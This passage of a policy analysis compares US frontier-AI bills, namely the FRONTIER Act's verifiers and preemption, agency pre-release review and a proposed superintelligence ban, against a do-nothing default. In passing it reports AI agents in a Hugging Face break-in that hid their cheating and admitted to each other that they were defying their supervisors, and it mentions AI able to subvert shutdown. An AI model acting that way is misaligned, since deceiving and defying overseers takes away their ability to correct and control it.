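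Some of the 2003 text is consistent with Demsetz's argument. It warns that government actions "can be unintentionally harmful", though Dudley points out that the 2023 draft removed this line. It also sets a presumption against controls on market entry, except where they are indispensable to protect health and safety. Supporters of AI licensing would therefore have to show that their scheme is indispensable for that purpose, and that disclosure or voluntary standards would not be enough.

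This method is hard to apply to catastrophic risks that haven't been quantified. OMB's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a guide to the Circular, includes separate steps for uncertainty and for effects that an agency can't quantify. OMB also called for probability analysis of important rules whose science is uncertain when it announced the Circular in 2003. But probability analysis needs data, and there is none yet from AI catastrophes. Compliance costs therefore appear as a precise figure, while the risk is only described in prose, which a busy official can skip.

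The Circular suggests a break-even test, which calculates how large an unquantified benefit would have to be to justify the cost. The Department of Homeland Security has used such tests for rules against terrorism. For the catastrophe priced above at $13 trillion, a rule that costs $1.3 billion a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly risk by one chance in 10,000. Nobody could show whether an AI rule achieves that. If the rule raised the risk by the same amount, it would add $1.3 billion a year in expected harm, as much as the cost of compliance. The test works when analysts know that a rule lowers the risk but not by how much, and in frontier AI they often don't know whether a rule lowers the risk or raises it.

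Analysts also give distant harms less weight when they discount the future. The 2003 Circular uses rates of 3% and 7% a year, and the 2023 version used 2%. A loss 30 years away counts for 13% of its value at a 7% rate and 55% at 2%. The choice of rate matters less for people who expect the main danger within ten years, since a loss ten years away counts for 51% at 7% and 82% at 2%.

A Trump order of January 2025 also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they issue a new one, regardless of the new rule's merits. National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026) describes how the Transportation Department has written this into its procedures, which also require a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned explanation for skipping it. An AI safety rule with large net benefits could fail because an agency had run out of rules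 to repeal.

These requirements apply only to rules that agencies write. They don't cover acts of Congress, treaties or orders to a single company, so nobody had to compare Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June 2026 order with leaving Fable 5 online.

The European Commission's 2021 Better Regulation Guidelines have a wider scope because they cover the laws the Commission proposes. Officials must define the problem, explain why the EU should act, compare the options with a baseline of no new policy, and say how they will monitor the results. An independent board reviews the quality of the work. The baseline includes expected trends and laws already adopted, but it normally leaves out laws that a future parliament might pass after a disaster.

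The guidelines had little effect on the rules for frontier AI. The Commission finished its impact assessment of the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later, during negotiations, so the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP never went through an impact assessment. The Commission also proposed the Digital Omnibus without a full one. Formal analysis takes time, so governments tend to skip it when they are in a hurry, which is also when they are most likely to make mistakes.

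### The dispute over acting under uncertainty

Narayanan and Kapoor think the expected-value approach is unworkable for AI. They argue that a probability is well founded if it comes from many similar past events, as in car insurance, or from an exact model, as in poker. Estimates of AI catastrophe have neither basis, and forecasters' numbers often differ by orders of magnitude. It is also uncertain whether a policy would help or harm, and by how much. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

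Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* on the legal site Lawfare, answers an earlier version of this argument. Governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He says the principle about controversial beliefs would, if taken seriously, invalidate a great many existing laws. He also thinks AI risk can be estimated in parts: the chance that somebody builds AI more capable than humans, the chance that its goals conflict with ours, and the chance that this leads to extinction. Past breakthroughs, misbehaving AI systems and the effects of invasive species give some evidence about each.

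Splitting the problem up makes the reasoning easier to check, but the answer is still imprecise. If the three parts have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%, the risk is 10%, but if each is really half as likely, the risk is 1.25%. Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the risk of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% did so, depending on how the question described the danger.

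Tokson mainly proposes the maximin rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He believes this favours early regulation, such as SB 1047. But in the example above, the worst outcome without the regulation is today's risk, and the worst outcome with it is today's risk plus 5 points. Maximin would therefore reject the regulation, even though its expected effect is good. Maximin supports a precaution only where the precaution can't increase the danger. Tokson accepts that regulation might be unjustified on other grounds, such as the benefits it would prevent.

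Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments prefer robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They mainly recommend building resilience, society's capacity to withstand shocks and limit the damage. Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, paying people who report software flaws, and helping to defend hospitals and power grids. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped the July 2026 break-in regardless of who sent the agents.

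Their 2026 essay sets a higher bar for "extraordinary" interventions, which restrict an activity before anyone has shown harm, fall on companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypass the normal process of government. Lutnick's order, which came a few weeks later, arguably did all three. The essay also warns that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into more onerous and less effective measures later, which is an argument from the third baseline.

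Resilience also has problems. It needs action from many agencies, schools, hospitals and companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is not known for being good at this. Some of their measures also fail their own test of robustness. For example, they favour open model releases while conceding that these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They want governments to stay ready to change course, but a government that later restricts open releases can't retrieve weights that have already been published.

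The criticism of invented probabilities is fair, and it applies to any claim that a bill would cut risk by exactly 3 points. But a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess. The break-even calculation at least shows what each side has to believe. In the example, an opponent must think the rule would backfire more than about a quarter of the time, and can then explain how.

The exchange over "evidence-based" AI policy produced more agreement. In 2024, seventeen researchers called for strong evidence before governments adopt measures that are hard to undo. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* replied in February 2025 that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to reveal and some harms are hard to measure. For instance, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Tobacco and oil companies also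 delayed regulation for years by calling for more evidence.

The reply distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules such as registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 such measures. It adds that lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers because the documents may turn up in court, so voluntary disclosure will tend to leave out the worst findings.

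Supporters of evidence-based policy have since endorsed many of the same measures, including public disclosure of safety practices and legal protection for outside researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor have too, and they count transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection among policies that help whatever AI turns out to be. *Radical Optionality*, from the Institute for Law & AI, starts from the opposite assumption, that there is a real possibility AI will transform society within ten years. It makes similar recommendations, advising governments to keep their options open and build expertise early.

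This agreement is the most useful result of the dispute, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* goes too far in calling the downside of registration practically negligible, because a federal registration law could also displace stronger state laws. Lawmakers could narrow the remaining dispute over substantive limits by agreeing in advance which evidence would trigger which limit, since people can agree on that even if they disagree about whether the evidence will ever appear.

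### Six criteria

The ways in which interventions fail suggest six questions to ask about any proposal. Each affects a different part of the formula.

| Criterion | Question | Effect of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to capture | Can the companies it covers weaken the rule or choose who checks them? | Lowers *p*, and raises *q* if the rule replaces a stronger one |
| Accuracy of target | Does the trigger track danger, and can anyone update it? | Lowers *R* and raises *K* |
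| Displacement | Would work move to less careful developers? | Raises *q* and *A* |
| Secrecy | Would fewer outsiders be able to examine the work? | Raises *A*, because mistakes last longer |
| Reversibility | Can a government undo the rule, and would the harm then stop? | Makes *A* permanent |
| Whether failure would be noticed | Who would find out, and how soon? | Makes repeal useless in practice |

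The same questions apply to the default, and a proposal does badly on a criterion only if it does worse than the default.

Adding up the six scores would be misleading, because one very bad answer can outweigh five good ones. A treaty that drove a reckless government to start a successful secret project would be a disaster even if no company had influenced its terms. How much each score should count also depends on the type of regulation. Capture matters most where companies choose their own auditors, and displacement matters little for a duty to publish a safety plan, because few developers would move abroad to avoid it.

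The last two criteria depend on each other. In the earlier example, adopting a rule and repealing it after a year if it backfired removed 1.4 points of risk. If officials have only a one-in-three chance of noticing that it has backfired, the reduction falls to 0.8 points. If they never notice, the reduction is 0.5 points, the same as for a rule that nobody can repeal.

Governments often lack the information they need to notice that a regulation is failing. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) warns that a narrow reading of the duty could leave some events unreported, such as the Hugging Face break-in, a May 2026 incident at the software distribution site RubyGems, and a breach of an Australian government health portal that June. A regulator that never hears of such events might conclude that its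 rule is working. Legislators can reduce this danger by defining in the law what would count as failure, such as a fall in developers' spending on safety or a shift of large training runs abroad. They can also pay someone other than the regulator to measure it, starting the year before the law takes effect.

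## Applying the comparison to current proposals

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three different designs for governing frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed private verifiers. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have a government office test models before release. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI. None is law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses when the new Congress begins, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills and can change them first.

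### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft from June and that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November.

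The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one before. Revenue and spending are totals over the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours |
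| Large | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Register, publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an outside auditor every year, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

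The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. Most violations carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes losing control of a model, even one that a company uses only internally. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours of discovering that its agents were involved. California's narrower definition may not cover that case.

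Other definitions are weaker. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product has no revenue, so it stays in the lowest tier and needs neither a framework nor an auditor, however dangerous its private work. As methods improve, developers will be able to match today's 10^26-operation models with far less computation. The Commerce Department can raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to amend the Act to cover the new models.

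Verifiers would apply a cost-benefit test, in which a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits, and the model has a 0.5% chance of causing the $13 trillion catastrophe from the previous section. The expected loss is $65 billion, so the model passes. Much of the evidence for the $100 billion estimate would presumably come from the developer.

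King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. The nonprofit Fathom (2026) also praises the bill, but it developed the verification model and has a stake in its success. Even so, Fathom wants the government to have more power to act before a catastrophe is imminent. That criticism seems right. When a verifier recommends a correction, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, but the bill doesn't require the developer to follow the recommendation, though regulations might.

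### Could a shortage of assessors act as a ban?

Few organisations can judge whether a frontier developer's safeguards are adequate. If a law forbade development without a verifier and no verifier had time, the law would in effect ban development, even though nobody had voted for a ban.

The bill mostly avoids this. The duty to hire a verifier begins one year after the Commerce Department first licenses one with capacity to take a client, so if nobody qualifies, the duty never begins. But a single verifier with room for one client is enough to start that one-year period for every very large developer. If there were five such developers and the licensed verifiers could serve only two, the other three could each face fines of up to $365 million a year. That is 22% of revenue for a company that only just reaches the top tier, with about $1.7 billion in yearly revenue, and 0.7% for one with $50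 billion.

These are fines, and the bill does not forbid a developer without a verifier from training or releasing a model. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, but a judge would probably hesitate to halt a company merely because every verifier was busy. A sudden shortage is more worrying, because the department must revoke a verifier's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete, and the bill gives that verifier's clients no grace period to find another.

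The yearly compliance audit has no such trigger. For existing large developers, it is due a year after enactment, whether or not enough auditors exist. Auditors need experience working with frontier safety specialists and must have no financial interest in the developer. A developer facing daily fines will probably take the first firm that meets these conditions, so a shortage is more likely to produce shallow audits than a ban. This prediction is untested because no market for these audits exists yet.

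Developers would also choose and pay their verifiers, which gives them a reason to look for a lenient one. To counter this, the bill sets conflict-of-interest rules and revokes the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had warned of the problem. The bill also makes verifiers almost immune from lawsuits, so the threat of losing the licence is the main restraint on them. Developers get no legal defence from passing, so the bill avoids the worst feature of California's SB 813. Each year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on how many verifiers exist, how much work they can handle and how independent they are.

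### State law could end before federal duties begin

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is the part most likely to make outcomes worse than the default. Under it, states could not "adopt or enforce" laws that put new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. A court might read "new" as exempting laws already in force, but the sponsors evidently didn't intend that.

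The clause has no starting date of its own, so it would apply from enactment. Most of the federal duties come later.

| Duty | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Report with each new model | In force | From enactment |
| Incident reports | In force | Once the Commerce Department opens a reporting channel, which it must do within 180 days |
| Safety framework | In force | One year after enactment |
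| Outside audit of compliance with the framework | None | One year after enactment |
| Outside judgement of whether the framework is adequate | None | One year after the first verifier with capacity gets a licence |

So for up to a year, no American government could make a developer keep a safety framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, warned of this gap when the bill appeared. ARI is not a neutral observer, because its president, Brad Carson, also helps lead Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic, but the dates in the bill confirm the gap.

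How much the gap matters depends on how soon the danger comes. As an invented example, suppose state laws remove one unit of risk a year, and the federal law removes nothing in its first year, 1.5 units in its second and 2.5 a year after that. In total, the federal law overtakes the state laws during the third year. If the states would otherwise have added strict audits that doubled their laws' effect from the second year, the federal law catches up only at the end of the fifth. People who expect the worst danger within two years should therefore object to the gap more than people who expect it in ten.

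The clause also protects companies that the federal duties don't reach, because the clause covers every AI developer and the bill's duties begin at 10^26 operations. A state therefore could not require the developer of a small, specialised biology model to get an outside audit for catastrophic risk, and the federal government would not require one either.

Among supporters, the office of Congressman Jay Obernolte promises "a single, clear national standard" that protects the public without slowing innovation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption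 that CCIA assumed. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. States enacted 131 of them in 2025, but the FRONTIER Act would displace only the few that deal with catastrophic risk.

At a panel on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. His point is fair for age checks on websites, his main example, but weak for a law whose heavier duties start at $1 billion of spending. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objecting to a three-year preemption clause because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The June draft had the three-year limit, but the bill as introduced has no expiry date, so his objection applies to it more strongly. Fiefia has a stake in the issue, because he plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would require safety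 protocols and incident reports.

Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she released an outline that would keep state laws in force where they are more protective than the bill, an arrangement called floor preemption. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. She has not released the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

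Floor preemption would remove most of the danger, but someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes. The bill gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, while SB 53 gives them 15 days for most incidents, but SB 53's safety framework duty is already in force. A court that compared whole laws might reach a different answer from one that compared them duty by duty. A simpler safeguard would be to end each state duty only when its federal counterpart begins.

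The main protection in the bill as introduced is that state attorneys general may help enforce the federal duties. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued in June that this keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure". But the protection has no effect until there are duties to enforce. If the bill passed unchanged, the sign of failure would be a developer weakening or withdrawing its safety framework during the first year, with no official able to object.

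### Emergency orders with rules

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", roughly a present danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Compared with Lutnick's order of June 2026, the bill adds many of the safeguards that were missing. The Secretary would have to:

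- give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time
- state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it
- tell Congress within three days
- show the developer the information behind the order and defend it at a hearing, if the developer asks for one

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the current use of ill-suited powers without due process is a serious problem that legislation should fix soon. By that standard, the bill is better than the default.

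The bill is worse in one respect, because courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary made it final. Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic after 23 days, but under the bill a developer could lose a model for 45 days before a judge considered whether the order was reasonable.

The standards could also stay unpublished. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only "if the Secretary has published methods" for making one, and the emergency section does not require the Secretary to publish any. A Secretary who publishes none therefore has less to prove. Another clause makes this procedure the only way for officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who gave a different reason, such as foreign access to the model, might still use export controls, as Lutnick did.

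The earlier comparison of reporting with silence shows how these powers could affect disclosure. At June's prices, a 45-day shutdown costs $500 million. Suppose a developer briefly loses control of a model, contains it, and expects a 50% chance of a shutdown if it reports the incident. Reporting then costs $250 million on average. If the developer hides the incident for 200 days and is discovered, it faces the shutdown and a fine of up to $200 million. With a 20% chance of discovery, silence costs up to $140 million on average. At the maximum fine, silence becomes more expensive than reporting once the chance of discovery exceeds about 36%. A verifier with access to staff and records could well raise it that far, so the emergency powers work better with verifiers than without them. Protecting employees who report dangers would raise the chance of discovery further, but the bill includes no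 such protection.

### Review by a government agency before release

IAPP notes that the June draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, favours government agency review of models before release. Hawley and Blumenthal included a version of this review in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in September 2025.

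Their bill would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and give the department whatever it requested, which could include code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered model without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

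The bill requires developers to take part in testing but does not require their models to pass, so a developer that had supplied everything could apparently release a model that did badly. This makes the bill milder than a licensing law, but officials could still hold up a release by asking for more material.

The department would also develop options for overseeing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". This provision gives nobody the power to take over a company. Congress would have to act on the advice, and the steel seizure case of 1952 makes it legally risky for a president to act without Congress. But the department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and would be a likely candidate to run a nationalised programme, so it would stand to gain from a plan it was advising on.

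Supporters of agency review have a good argument about incentives, since government testers don't depend on a developer's fees. Government testers can also use classified knowledge of what attackers are trying to do. Testing before release can prevent harm that an incident report could only describe afterward.

Delay is the most likely way for such a scheme to end up worse than the default. Suppose the agency can finish 10 evaluations a year and developers submit 12 models. The queue grows by two models a year, and after three years a new model waits about seven months. This does little harm if developers may release models while the tests continue, but if they must wait for approval, the queue becomes a partial ban whose length depends on the agency's budget.

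The history of American drug approval after 1962 is evidence that this can happen. Companies that want to release models quickly have an interest in stressing the harm from delay, while the agency has an interest in downplaying it.

Delay would also shift risk inside the company, because a developer waiting for permission to sell a model can keep using it internally, where fewer outsiders would notice a fault. The model involved in the Hugging Face break-in had not been released, so a rule about deployment would not have stopped that test. The duty to hand over materials that Hawley and Blumenthal propose might cover such a model, but only if the department knew to ask. Collecting model weights in one department would also create a valuable target for thieves.

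The seven-year limit is the bill's main guard against a slow agency, but a blunt one. A deadline for each evaluation, after which the developer could go ahead, would address delays directly, though it would also tempt an overworked office to rush. The department could show whether the scheme was failing by publishing the median wait and how long each model had been used internally before release. A rise in both would mean that review had shifted risk to internal use, where it is harder for outsiders to see.

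### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced the bill that day, but his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* called it "forthcoming legislation", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not yet released the full text.

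The plan would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI. It would also stop other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. An automatically generated summary, OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026), gives the maximum penalty as 20 years in prison.

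Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition is broad enough that a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet it, since it requires neither better-than-human ability nor competence at everything. The Act's other criterion is whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is much closer to the danger Sanders and Casar describe, but nobody knows how to test for it safely.

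The ban would also cover AI able to subvert shutdown commands, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The site quotes Sanders' main argument, that the heads of the AI companies admit they don't fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control. The incidents of 2026 support his point about control. Axios reports that in the Hugging Face attack, agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

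Heavy criminal penalties could make such incidents harder to discover. A researcher who finds that a new model has a banned ability may have found evidence of a crime by an employer or colleague. Some researchers would report it, but others would stop testing for banned abilities. The final text could reduce this danger by punishing only people who knowingly build such systems and by protecting anyone who promptly reports one.

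As the sponsors describe the bill, both the ban and the pause would take effect whether or not other countries adopted similar measures. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the pause would end when an American agency is ready, regardless of what China does. Displacement is therefore the most serious threat to the plan.

The pause could last about two and a half years if an AI agency took as long as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010 and which issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. In that time, effective computation could grow about 150-fold at the 7.5-fold yearly rate used earlier, or 16-fold if methods improved but clusters did not. A president could also end the pause early with weak rules or prolong it by leaving the agency without a head.

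Chinese developers have very roughly a fifth of America's computing power. If effective computation grows 7.5-fold a year, that puts them about ten months behind. If the United States paused and Chinese growth were only fourfold a year, because of chip controls and because Chinese developers could no longer copy American methods, they would need about 14 months to reach the level where the Americans stopped. Under these assumptions, a pause by the United States alone would delay progress in the world's most advanced AI by about a year, after which the leading developers would be outside American law.

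An extra year has some value, especially to people who think the default is very dangerous. The pause does harm later if the new leaders are less careful or if Congress panics and ends it all at once. This estimate comes from a crude model, and nobody can test it without a pause.

The provision that guards against displacement is the instruction to seek agreements, which requires only an attempt. The history of biological weapons gives the sponsors only some encouragement. A treaty followed America's decision to give them up alone, but the Soviet Union cheated on it. Delaying the ban until China accepted the same limits, with inspections, would prevent most of the displacement, but the ban might then never take effect.

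American AI companies will certainly warn that a ban would give China the lead. They would lose a great deal of money under a ban, but their warning could still be true. The clearest sign that they were right would be a foreign developer releasing a model stronger than any American one during the pause, while no agreement was close. If the ban also covered China, the threat would instead come from covert projects, and the methods for detecting those are mostly untested.

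### The designs side by side

The table compares each design with the default. The FRONTIER Act column covers the bill as introduced, and the ban column covers a ban by the United States alone. "Evidence" means data or a comparable historical case, "model" means a calculation from assumptions, and "argument" means untested reasoning.

| Criterion | FRONTIER Act | Hawley and Blumenthal's agency review | Sanders and Casar's ban |
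|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to capture | Better than voluntary audits, though developers choose their verifiers (argument) | Better, because testers don't depend on fees (argument) | Lobbying would shift to the rules that end the pause (argument) |
| Accuracy of target | Worsens with time, because officials can't lower the threshold as methods improve (evidence) | Also worsens if the compute threshold stays fixed (evidence) | Poor, because the definition may cover existing models (argument) |
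| Displacement | Small, because compliance is cheap beside training costs (argument) | Small at first, larger if queues grow (model) | Large after about a year (model) |
| Secrecy | Better, because verifiers also see internal use (argument) | Mixed, because delay lengthens internal use (argument) | Worse, because criminal penalties discourage disclosure (argument) |
| Reversibility | Congress can repeal the duties, but preemption never expires (argument) | Good, with expiry after seven years (argument) | Poor, because a lead may be lost and capabilities may jump (model) |
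| Whether failure would be noticed | Likely, through yearly reports on verifiers (argument) | Delays would show, but lost benefits mostly would not (evidence) | Foreign releases would show, but secret projects might not (evidence) |
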